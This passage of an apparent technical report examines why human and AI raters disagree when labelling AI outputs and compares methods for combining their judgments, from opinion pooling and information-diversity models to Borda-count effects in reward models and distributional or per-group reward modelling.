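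In another dataset, people disagreed much more about whether fear was present in a text than about whether anger was. Among those who saw an emotion, ratings of its strength varied by a similar amount for every emotion. This is a reason to ask raters separately whether an answer contains an error and how serious the error is.

### When experts apply different standards

A rater's explanation is more convincing when it matches their scores. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. After training together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and potential harm. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, so at most 30% of the variance on any quality came from differences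 between the replies. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies involving suicide than about replies involving ADHD.

They agreed least about "boundaries", or how clearly a reply stated the limits of an AI system. Expert C gave 92% of the replies a 2, while Expert A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. In an interview afterwards, C said they gave high scores only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C also said that few replies contained the reminder, which would explain why C gave nearly all of them a 2.

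Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts followed different professional frameworks. Expert A put safety first, B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and C emphasised the user's culture. They doubt that more training or discussion could resolve this, but they didn't clarify the boundaries scale and have the experts rescore the replies. The experts would probably have agreed much more if they had answered two separate questions, whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. They might still have disagreed about whether the reminder should be compulsory.

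The disagreement may have other causes. Expert B pointed out that raters had to imagine the user and might imagine different people. A short description of the user could reduce this problem. Each expert scored each reply only once, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement was noise. It also had only one expert per framework, so it can't separate the effect of a framework from the effect of one person's habits.

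The case for C's framework has another weakness. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every scale, but later treat C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw the most danger. If 5 was the best score, C was the most lenient of the three raters on harm and the strictest on boundaries, which fits less well with a single demanding outlook.

### Unclear rules in AI constitutions and specifications

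Some developers write a document, called a *constitution* or *model specification*, that describes how they want their AI systems to behave, and AI judges then use it to rate outputs. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. Five AI judges decided whether replies in real conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. Among the rules with the most disagreement was one that replies must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, which is hard to apply to most everyday requests.

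He and colleagues then had software reword five unclear rules. They had one AI model apply each rule in 12 ways, such as reading it narrowly or broadly, and measured disagreement as *entropy*, which is 0 when all 12 verdicts agree and 1 when they split evenly. Average entropy was between 0.27 and 0.41 before the rewording and between 0.02 and 0.10 after it. All 12 verdicts came from the same model, so different models or people might disagree more.

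Rewording can also change what a rule requires. One rule originally required replies to discourage and oppose torture, while the new version only requires them not to promote or condone it. A strict reader could say that a soup recipe breaks the original rule, because it does nothing to oppose torture, but it clearly follows the new one. Seven people compared the old and new rules, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the chosen versions, but some of the agreement between raters may still have come from making the rule less demanding.

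Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three AI judges check 5,000 replies against OpenAI's specification. Agreement was moderate (kappa 0.42). Differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged almost the same share of replies, 35.5% and 36.5%, but gave different verdicts on 23% of the replies.

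In one case, a parent asked an AI system for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and it wrote one. o3 accepted the reply because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. Both judges saw the same reply and the same rules but applied different criteria for accuracy. A sentence in the specification about whether omissions count as inaccuracy could resolve the disagreement.

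Other disagreements arise because two rules conflict. OpenAI's specification instructed models to assume users have good intentions, but also restricted information that could cause harm. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes research showing that raters have considerable discretion when principles conflict or leave gaps. Defining each principle more precisely won't help if the specification doesn't specify which one takes priority.

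### Clarifying the rule and rating again

To find out whether raters disagree because a rule is unclear or because they have different values, a developer can clarify the rule and have them rate the same items again. Some projects only clarify the rule. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), for example, used about 50 trial items to improve its guidelines before five people labelled the main set. It argues that unclear guidelines can't be the main cause of the remaining disagreement, because the five people gave five different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, since an unclear phrase could easily split raters into two groups instead of five.

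A better test needs a control group and a second question. Suppose a rule says that replies about mental health must "set clear boundaries", and pairs of raters disagree on 30% of replies. The developer randomly gives half the raters a clearer rule, that the reply must say it comes from an AI. The other half rate the replies again under the old rule. Everyone also reports whether they personally consider each reply acceptable. The invented results show how often pairs of raters disagree:

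| Question | Old rule | Clearer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply follow the rule? | 28% | 6% |
| Is the reply acceptable in your own view? | 27% | 26% |

When the rule's wording changed, the raters nearly stopped disagreeing about whether replies followed it, so most of that disagreement had come from the wording. But they still disagreed about what makes a reply acceptable. A developer who asked only about the rule might conclude that the raters now shared values, when they had only agreed to apply the same definition.

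If disagreement about the rule had stayed near 28%, the new wording might still have been unclear, or some raters might have been following their own views. To tell which, the developer could try the opposite clarification, that a reply needs no reminder as long as it suggests professional help. Raters who had only been confused should be able to follow either version, while raters who put their own values first will follow only the version they like.

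For some rules, any clarification favours one set of values. Claude's constitution asks for replies that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Oesterling and colleagues point out that making this rule more precise would mean choosing whose understanding of those words counts. Another round of rating can show whether people can apply the chosen definition consistently, but the developer still has to justify choosing it.

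## Combining judgments when raters hold different information

When raters disagree because they have seen different things, each may know something useful. The developer needs a single label or probability, which should reflect everything the raters know. Averaging their probabilities usually doesn't achieve this.

Suppose two raters both start with a probability of 0.5 that an AI system's answer is correct. One runs the code in the answer and the other looks up a source. Each finds something mildly reassuring and moves to 0.7, so their average is 0.7. Each finding raised the odds from 1 to 7/3. If the findings are independent given whether the answer is correct, someone who had seen both would have odds of 49/9, a probability of 0.84. If both raters had looked up the same source, there would be only one finding, and 0.7 would be right.

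The combined judgment also depends on the prior. Suppose the raters know that 90% of this system's answers are correct. A rater who ends at 0.7 must then have found evidence against the answer, which cut the odds that it is correct from 9 to 7/3. Two independent findings of this kind would cut the odds to about 0.6, a probability of 0.38. The combined evidence therefore suggests that the answer is probably wrong, even though each rater thinks it is probably correct.

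For independent evidence and a shared prior, the general rule is

combined log odds = prior + sum of each rater's change from the prior.

This rule gives no weight to raters who have learned nothing. Ben never checked the citation in the medical answer and stayed at his prior of 0.2, while Ana moved from 0.2 to 0.67. The rule gives 0.67, whereas averaging their judgments gives 0.43, which would pass the answer.

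### Matching the rule to the evidence

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List compare three ways of combining probabilities in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016). *Linear pooling* averages the probabilities. *Geometric pooling* averages their logarithms, which for a yes-or-no question amounts to averaging the log odds. *Multiplicative pooling* multiplies the probabilities, which for a yes-or-no question with a prior of 0.5 amounts to multiplying the odds. If two raters give 0.9 and 0.6, the three rules give quite different results:

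| Rule | Calculation | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 | 0.75 |
| Geometric | Odds of √(9 × 1.5) = 3.67 | 0.79 |
| Multiplicative | Odds of 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 | 0.93 |

Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be justified as a procedure for giving everyone a say, but not as a way of getting closer to the truth. They recommend geometric pooling when people have the same information and multiplicative pooling when each person's information is private.

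Their reasons concern what happens when new evidence arrives. Suppose a failed test should divide the odds by 3. If both raters see it, the result should be the same whether they update before the developer combines their probabilities or the developer updates the combined figure. Geometric pooling gives 0.55 either way. Linear pooling gives 0.54 if the raters update first and 0.50 if the developer updates the combined figure. Multiplicative pooling counts the test twice if both raters update on it, so the combined odds fall by a factor of 9.

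If only one rater sees the test, multiplicative pooling correctly lowers the combined odds by a factor of 3. Geometric pooling lowers them by a factor of only √3, because it averages the odds of the rater who saw the test with the unchanged odds of the rater who didn't.

Most raters share some evidence, because they have all read the answer, but some have also found evidence of their own. One solution is to ask each rater for a probability after reading the answer and again after looking things up. The developer could average the log odds from the first round, because they come from the same evidence, and then add each rater's later change in log odds. This would still count a source twice if two raters found it separately.

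### When raters share some of their evidence

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show that we can't work out how to combine forecasts from the forecasts alone. For example, a basket contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two people each see it land heads once. Both should give a probability of 2/3 that it is the two-headed coin. The combined probability is also 2/3 if they saw the same toss, but 4/5 if they saw different tosses.

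Their *partial information framework* treats each forecast as the correct probability given some set of evidence:

pᵢ = P(event | evidence used by forecaster i).

The forecasters share a prior and update correctly, so their forecasts differ only because they used different evidence. Their forecasts are *calibrated*, which means that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The ideal combined forecast would use all of their evidence. The person combining the forecasts usually sees only the forecasts themselves, so a more realistic goal is the best probability given those forecasts and what is known about how the evidence overlaps.

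That probability is often more extreme than the average. A forecaster with little evidence should stay near the prior, and the group as a whole has more evidence than most of its members. Forecasting researchers had long known that moving the average away from 0.5, toward 0 or 1, often made it more accurate. They call this *extremizing*, or sharpening. Satopää and colleagues proved that in their model, if forecasters have different evidence, the average of their forecasts is more likely to need sharpening than not. (They averaged on the probit scale, which is similar to log odds.)

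To work out how much sharpening to do, they imagine a large pool of small pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against. The event happens if the pieces add up to more than zero, and each forecaster sees the sum of some of them. A covariance matrix then describes who knows what. Suppose each of two raters has a fifth of the pool, and half of what each has is also available to the other:

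| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rater 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The numbers on the diagonal measure how much each rater knows, and the 0.1 measures how much of that information they share. If both raters give 0.7, the best combined probability in this model is 0.77. It would be 0.89 with no overlap and 0.70 with complete overlap. The no-overlap figure is higher than the earlier 0.84 because the pool model then treats the raters' evidence as unrelated overall, while the earlier example treated it as unrelated once we know whether the answer is correct.

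They tested a simple version, which assumes that all forecasters have the same amount of information and that every pair shares the same amount of it. The test used forecasts of 123 world events by 44 "superforecasters", chosen from a forecasting tournament for their accuracy the previous year. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The plain average scored 0.132, the average of the log odds 0.128 and the new method 0.123. Always predicting the share of events that happened would have scored 0.152. The new method beat that baseline by 0.029, and the plain average beat it by 0.020.

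In *Partial Information Framework*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) estimated a full matrix to allow for some forecasters knowing more than others, using the 100 most active forecasters from the same tournament. Compared with averaging log odds, their method reduced the typical error by about 2% for forecasts made 90 to 120 days before an event was due to be settled, 17% at 60 to 90 days and 21% at 30 to 60 days. They suggest that nobody has much useful private information to combine when an event is far off.

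The estimated matrix also made sense. On a scale where 1 means knowing everything relevant, superforecasters averaged 0.80, other team members 0.50 and people working alone 0.47. Two superforecasters from the same team had relatively large overlap in their information. The method estimated these values without using any outcomes, from how far each person's forecasts moved from the prior and how closely they matched other people's.

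To do this for ratings, a developer would need probabilities instead of labels and the same raters judging many of the same items. The tournament data covered 49 to 60 events in each period, with nearly half the forecasts missing. Three to five occasional raters per item would rarely provide enough data for a full matrix, so the version with a single overlap is more realistic.

### How much of the variation is information?

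The partial information framework assumes forecasts contain no noise, so it treats every difference between them as a difference in evidence. Its success shows that combining evidence this way can help, but noise may still matter. If forecasts vary mostly because of noise, plain averaging works well because random errors cancel out.

The bias-information-noise model of Satopää and colleagues (2021) allows for both. *Bias* is the average gap between a forecaster's reading of the evidence and the truth. *Information* is the covariance between that reading and the truth. *Noise* is the rest of the reading's variance. In another version of the earlier coin example, a forecaster predicting two heads hears the results of two tosses, without realizing that only one of them counts. If both are heads, the forecaster gives a probability of 1, and otherwise 0. These forecasts have a variance of 0.1875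 and a covariance with the outcome of 0.0625, so a third of the variance is information and the rest is noise.

In the model's estimates for the same tournament, noise caused about half of the removable error, and bias and missing information caused about a quarter each. A short course in probability reduced the error of people working alone by 6.2% through less noise and 0.8% through less bias, with no gain from information. Even the superforecasters' advantage came mainly from less noise. The model divides the improvement among the three causes with the averaging method used earlier for raters A and B.

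The model's "noise" can include consistent mistakes in interpreting evidence, so these results don't mean that half of the error was noise in this report's sense.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, used the model to examine ways of combining forecasts. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, including prediction markets, also reduced bias and drew more information from the group. They warn that averaging can work poorly when people disagree because each has private knowledge.

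One method in that comparison uses the size of the disagreement to estimate the noise. If two well-calibrated forecasters share a prior, they should rarely give probabilities as far apart as 0.95 and 0.05, because at least one of those confident forecasts would have to be wrong. Frequent disagreements this large suggest that some of the variation is noise. The method needs the shared prior, and the paper cites earlier work by Dietrich to support the claim that private information can't be merged without it. The forecasters hadn't routinely reported their priors, so the researchers used 0.5 as the prior.

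In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the bias-information-noise model to AI forecasters. They trained copies of the language model GPT-OSS-120B to predict news events, rewarding each copy under one of five scoring rules. Under all five rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving an honest probability. On 965 new questions, the error fell from 0.1861 before training to 0.1648 for the copy trained on the Brier score and 0.1653 for the copy trained on a logarithmic score.

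Those two copies were almost equally accurate, but the Brier-trained copy had gained the most information, while the log-trained copy had the least noise. Turtel and colleagues trained each copy only once for the main comparison, but they found the same difference when they retrained those two with three random starting points.

They suggest that a noisy forecaster with little bias may be a good choice when people can average several of its forecasts, while a less noisy one may be better when people act on a single forecast. The same would make sense for AI judges. A developer could compare judges on items with known answers, such as code with reliable hidden tests. The results might not apply to judgments of tone, which have no outcome to measure information against.

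### Asking raters what others will say

A large majority can be wrong if only a few people have the decisive fact. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large, famous city in that state. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. The two groups were about equally confident, so weighting votes by confidence didn't help.

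But those who said yes thought nearly everyone would agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. Prelec and colleagues therefore propose choosing the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

In an invented example, raters think an answer is equally likely to be sound or to contain a hidden error. They know about 90% of raters pass a sound answer and 60% pass one with a hidden error, because only some raters notice the error. A majority will therefore pass the answer in either case. By Bayes' rule, a rater who passes it should think it has a 60% chance of being sound and predict that 78% of raters will pass it. A rater who fails it should put that chance at 20% and predict that 66% will pass it.

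| | If the answer is sound | If it has a hidden error |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who pass it | 90% | 60% |
| Average prediction | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Surprisingly popular verdict | Pass | Fail |

The average prediction lies between 60% and 90% because nobody is certain which case they are in. The true share is either 60% or 90%, so comparing it with the average prediction shows which case is the actual one.

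Prelec and colleagues proved that no method using only votes and confidence levels can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. In their proof, two questions get the same votes with the same confidence, but the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. The responses differ only in people's predictions of how others will vote.

The method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote on 490 items, which included general knowledge questions, the prices of artworks and images of skin lesions that dermatologists diagnosed. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people usually predicted a nearly even split, so their predictions gave the method little information. Even professionals tended to guess low on the artworks, because they knew that expensive works are rare. The method corrected for this by accepting a high price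 when only about 25% of the professionals voted for it.

The method is guaranteed to work only if raters agree on how likely each verdict would be if the answer were sound or unsound, they vote and predict honestly, and there are enough of them to give a reliable percentage. In simulations the method was nearly perfect with large groups and good but fallible with small ones, so three to five raters per item is probably too few. It can only find the best answer given what the raters know. It can't catch an error that nobody has noticed, because no minority will vote against the answer.

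### Why exchanging verdicts may not reveal the evidence

Raters could instead discuss their verdicts until each has taken the others' knowledge into account. Aumann's coin example showed that two people with the same prior can sometimes work out each other's evidence from a single number. In *Public Disagreement*, Sethi and Yildiz (2012) asked what happens when people start with different priors and don't know one another's.

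Suppose a rater scores an answer 6 by averaging their prior with the score the evidence supports. If their prior was 4, the evidence supported an 8, and if their prior was 8, the evidence supported a 4. If we don't know the prior, we can't tell whether the 6 reflects good evidence or a generous rater.

Sethi and Yildiz proved that when people's priors are unknown and unrelated to one another, people never learn some of each other's private evidence. Everyone announces a view, updates on what the others said and announces again. Announcements after the first round add no information, because the others could already have calculated them from that round. If a fixed amount of evidence is spread over a very large group, communication fails completely, and people end up about as far apart as their priors were.

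Exchanging numbers can even create a disagreement. In one of their examples, two people both have a prior of 1 and see evidence that points to 1, so both announce 1. But one comes from a group whose priors average 0, and the other from a group whose priors average 2. The person from the low group assumes that the other started near 2 and must have seen evidence for a lower number, so drops to 0.8. The person from the high group reasons the opposite way and rises to 1.2. They end up disagreeing because each misjudged the other's prior.

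If people's priors are correlated, exchanging numbers eventually reveals their evidence in nearly all cases. How someone reacts to another person's number shows what prior they expected that person to have and, because the priors are related, what their own prior is. But this takes far more statistical skill than raters are likely to have.

In this model, knowing everyone's prior has the same effect as sharing the evidence directly. It reduces the average gap between groups whose typical priors differ, although people with very different priors may disagree more once they know each other's priors. A developer who can't share the evidence should therefore at least record each rater's probability before the rater sees the answer.

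### Choosing a method

A developer has three main ways to use what different raters know:

| Method | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Circulate the evidence and have everyone rate again | Evidence that raters can write down or link to | The cost of a second round |
| Give informed raters more weight | A log of what each rater saw | Informed raters may also interpret evidence unusually |
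| Combine the ratings with a formula | Probabilities, a prior and an estimate of the overlap | It can be badly overconfident |

Circulating the evidence is usually the safest choice for important items, because the developer doesn't have to guess how the raters' evidence overlaps. A randomized trial on a sample, like the two-round study described earlier, could test whether circulating evidence changes enough ratings to justify the extra work. Once everyone has the same evidence, the developer should average the new ratings rather than multiply the odds, because multiplying would count the same facts once per rater.

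Weighting works best when one rater has seen everything the other has and more. If the two interpret evidence alike, the better-informed rater's judgment already reflects what the other knows, as with Ana and Ben. Weighting works less well when each has seen something the other hasn't, because the weighted average lies between their two judgments and the right answer may not.

A formula is most useful when there are too many items for a second round. A simple one would be

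combined log odds = prior + m × average change from the prior,

where m is 1 if all the raters used the same evidence and equals the number of raters if their evidence is independent. With the two raters who moved from 0.5 to 0.7, an m of 1.5 gives 0.78. A developer could choose the value of m that works best on a set of items with known answers, then use it on similar items. If the projects collect only yes-or-no labels, this formula won't work, though the surprisingly popular method might if there are enough raters.

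### When sharpening does harm

All of this sharpening assumes that raters interpret evidence alike. In the 2015 paper, Satopää and colleagues note that each forecaster could have a personal interpretation, but they assume a common one because learning the details of each would hardly be possible.

Suppose five raters read the same file about an answer. Each starts at a probability of 0.5 that the answer is correct, but they weigh the evidence differently and end up with log odds of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. The average is 0.9, a probability of 0.71. Suppose also that 71% of answers with ratings like these are correct. A developer who wrongly assumes the raters differ because each has private evidence would add up the log odds, get 4.5 and report a probability of 0.99.

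| Reported probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.71 (average log odds) | 0.21 |
| 0.50 (ignoring the raters) | 0.25 |
| 0.99 (added log odds) | 0.28 |

The developer would do better to ignore the raters than to sharpen their judgments this way. Estimating from the ratings how much evidence the raters share may not prevent this mistake. The partial information model treats similar forecasts as a sign of shared evidence, so when raters disagree because of interpretation, it can underestimate how much evidence they share and sharpen too much.

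If the raters were comparing two answers, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the sharpened figure would reproduce the error, learning a gap of 4.5 points instead of 0.9. If the raters differed only in taste, sharpening would make a preference held by 71% of people seem nearly unanimous.

The surprisingly popular method can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose 60% of raters pass a blunt reply and 40% fail it as rude, and everyone has read the same words. The lenient raters predict that 90% will pass it, because they can't see why anyone would object. The strict raters are used to being outvoted and correctly predict 60%. The average prediction is 78%, so "fail" wins because it gets more votes than predicted. This happens because the strict raters predicted the vote better, although they know nothing more about the reply than the others.

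A developer should therefore run the two-round study on a sample before sharpening the average. If sharing the evidence hardly reduces the spread of ratings, the disagreement gives little reason to go beyond the average.

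## Combining judgments when raters interpret the same evidence differently

Suppose two panels of 101 raters judge whether replies follow a rule, and both split about 60 to 40. In the first panel, each rater is independently right 60% of the time, so the majority is right about 98% of the time, because independent errors rarely form a majority. In the second panel, everyone has the same evidence, but 60% of raters read the rule one way and 40% read it another way. Adding raters won't change that split, and the majority vote will follow the more common reading whenever the two conflict.

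The problem is hard to see with a small panel. If three raters are drawn at random from the second population, the minority reading wins about 35% of the time. Adding raters makes the labels more consistent, but it doesn't show which reading is better.

A developer needs to know who gave each rating to tell the two panels apart, just as when telling unsure raters from firmly divided ones. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording who disagrees with whom, and on which items, before deciding how a system should act on the disagreement.

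### What ordinary training does with a split

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is and how they understood the instructions. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by a voting rule called *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

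In a hypothetical example, a user asks for a crash diet. Answer A gives a full plan, B gives a milder plan with warnings, and C refuses. Sixty percent of raters take "helpful" to mean doing what the user asked, and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% take it to mean serving the user's health, and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
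| A (full plan) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B (milder plan) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| C (refusal) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

A beats both others in direct comparisons, but B has the highest Borda count. A reward model fitted to these votes would score B about 0.3 points above A and predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the reward model fits the data as well as it can, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate:

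Borda count of y = average over z of 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))).

Here r(y) is the reward of answer y, and z is an answer compared with y. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda count has the higher reward.

B may be a sensible choice, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues point out that Borda count favors broadly accepted answers over those with narrow majority support, and that critics think this rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts it as a failure when the rule doesn't choose an answer that beats every other one head to head.

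Either way, the result can depend on choices that look technical. If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, as many do, the reward model ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. This ranking method, the *Copeland rule*, puts A first. Removing the refusal from the comparisons also puts A first. So does adding three paraphrases of A. Raters split evenly between A and its copies, but B loses to the copies, so B's average falls more than A's and A leads by 0.54 to 0.52. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies are common in AI-written answers, and describe a method that gives less weight to crowded groups of similar answers.

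Raters could also manipulate the result. If the 60% who like A pretended to prefer the refusal to B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count can give people a reason to misreport their preferences.

Votes also don't record how much people care. In another of their examples, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Suppose this information is worth −1 to each of the 80% who don't need it and +10 to each of the 20% who do. Its average value is +1.2, but it loses the vote four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data. They also warn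 that giving the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. In practice, a change that improves one answer's score also affects the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can then rank an answer above one that every rater prefers to it.

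### What happens to divided cases in practice

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that standard reward models' scores couldn't distinguish pairs of answers on which raters had strong opposite preferences from pairs on which they agreed. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority label didn't help.

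Vague prompts accounted for 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22% of those in HelpSteer2. In these cases, each answer addressed a different valid reading of the prompt. Other disagreements were about whether or how to refuse.

An AI judge chose a winner about as often when people were strongly divided (76% of such pairs in MultiPref) as when they agreed (73%). Choosing winners in disputed cases can penalize a developer who has a consistent policy for them. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that uses an AI judge. On 21 of them, some systems complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. When a system asked what a vague request meant, it lost in five cases out of six.

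More recent work suggests that the question raters answer is part of the problem. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysian participants judged whether each of three answers was acceptable, instead of choosing the best one. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three people who judged them. Keeping only the most accepted answer would discard the others. For example, according to the paper, 1957 and 1963 can both be reasonable answers to when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

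The 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of the prompts would have met the same test. Participants' written reasons are better evidence. In one case, they accepted an answer about solidarity with Gaza at work because it balanced moral principle against career obligations, although another answer had more support. The study still makes a good case against forced choices, which produce a winner even when raters would accept either answer.

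Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Reward Models* that ratings often form separate groups instead of spreading around an average, as happened for 28% of the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, by contrast, raters agreed completely about harmlessness on 87% of pairs. So developers may need to handle divided views far more often on helpfulness than on safety.

### Clarifying the rule or averaging the errors

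A developer who knows what the rule should mean can write it down and have people rate the items again. This often takes the least work, and it gives future raters a rule to follow. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) also suggests working on guidelines to increase agreement, because models are better at predicting raters who agree with others. As with the mental health replies, though, raters may apply the new rule consistently without agreeing with it.

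Averaging makes sense when raters interpret evidence differently because of errors in judging a fact. Raters A and B, for example, gave the same failed test weights of −2 and −3. The right weight depends on how often correct code fails that test, which the developer may be able to measure. Until it is measured, the average is a reasonable estimate, provided that the raters don't all make the same mistake. The average doesn't need to be made more extreme, because both raters used the same evidence.

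If raters disagree about what "correct" means, no true value lies between their answers. Suppose half of them require code to handle an empty file and the other half don't. Code that fails only on an empty file would then average 0.5, which isn't its score under either standard.

### Keeping a distribution of rewards

A *distributional reward model* predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested two early versions on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The models had no information about which quality a rater had judged. The researchers then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick an AI system into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher than a safe one 25% of the time. One distributional model did so 32% of the time using its average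 score, but only 13% using a score near the bottom of its predicted range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was still 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

Scoring an answer by its worst likely rating works well for responses to jailbreak attempts, but on other questions it lets a small group of critics veto an answer. If 5% of raters hate blunt answers, a system trained on these scores may never give one to any user.

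*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* shows that these models also need more than comparisons, because votes between pairs can't determine both the average and the spread of an answer's rewards. If two answers have average rewards of 1 and 0 and a standard deviation of 1 each, about 76% of raters should prefer the first. Multiplying both averages and both standard deviations by 10 gives the same 76%. The solution is to collect two more labels for each answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If the thresholds for these labels are 0 and 2, and 84% of raters say an answer passes the first and 16% the second, its average and standard deviation must both be 1. The experiments took these labels from AI judges and other reward models, so the method still needs a test with labels from people.

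A normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't represent two camps of raters. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* can predict a distribution of any shape. It predicted separate groups of scores for 63% of the answers that people had rated both very high and very low, but also for 38% of the answers on which people nearly agreed, so a predicted split is only a rough sign that raters disagree.

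Wang and colleagues tried two uses for the predicted spread. Lowering the scores of answers with a wide spread improved the choice of the best answer by less than 0.4 percentage points. Setting aside the 30% of decisions where the model's predictions were least certain raised accuracy on the rest by 5 to 7 points on one benchmark. For now, these models may be more useful for selecting which items people should look at.

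### Modeling raters or groups separately

A distribution shows that raters disagree but not which opinions the same raters tend to hold. A developer could instead train a reward model for each rater or for each group of like-minded raters. In the diet example, one model would score the full plan higher and the other would score the milder plan higher, and each would apply a consistent standard to new questions.

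The developer still has to decide what the system does with the differing judgments. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes three established goals: presenting the range of reasonable views (*Overton* pluralism), adapting to a chosen viewpoint (*steerable* pluralism), and matching how common each view is in a population (*distributional* pluralism). It points out that a person in a conversation sees one reply at a time. A system could therefore match the population well on average while giving each user only one view.

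*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* found that models of individual raters were more accurate for raters who agreed with others, and these raters need separate models least. Having more labels from a rater made no significant difference, so collecting more data from people with unusual opinions may not make their models more accurate. Halpern and colleagues also mention the risk that a system that adapts to each user may reinforce that user's existing beliefs.

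Grouping raters by age or nationality can also be misleading, since people in the same group often have different values. Grouping them by how they rate is safer, and annotator policy models could help describe what each group objects to.

### Choosing a voting rule openly

Since ordinary training already applies a voting rule, a developer could choose one deliberately. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed training objectives that approximate two alternatives to Borda count: the Copeland rule and the *Kemeny rule*, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes. Both rules would put A first in the diet example. So far they have tested the objectives only on artificial data.

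Majority rule can produce cycles. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No single set of scores can represent these results. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain at a large scale if preferences can take any form. Real preferences usually have some structure. For example, cycles can't occur if raters differ only in how cautious they want an answer to be, and each rater likes answers less the further they are from the level of caution that rater prefers.

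A *maximal lottery* handles cycles by choosing answers at random from a mix that no other mix would beat on average. In the circular example, each answer would appear a third of the time. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains an AI system toward this kind of result without a reward model, by comparing its answers with those of a competing version. But when one answer beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, so the 40% in the diet example would get nothing.

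No voting rule meets every reasonable condition, so a developer has to decide which conditions matter least. Naming the rule lets other people check it and object to it. But a vote counts raters' conclusions regardless of their reasons.

### Who should decide, and whether safety needs one standard

Raters are also not chosen to represent the public, and they may not include the people a reply might harm. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites research arguing that when few raters belong to the group a statement targets, the majority label may be consistently wrong. It also describes *jury learning*, in which a model predicts each rater's verdict and the developer states how much weight each group gets.

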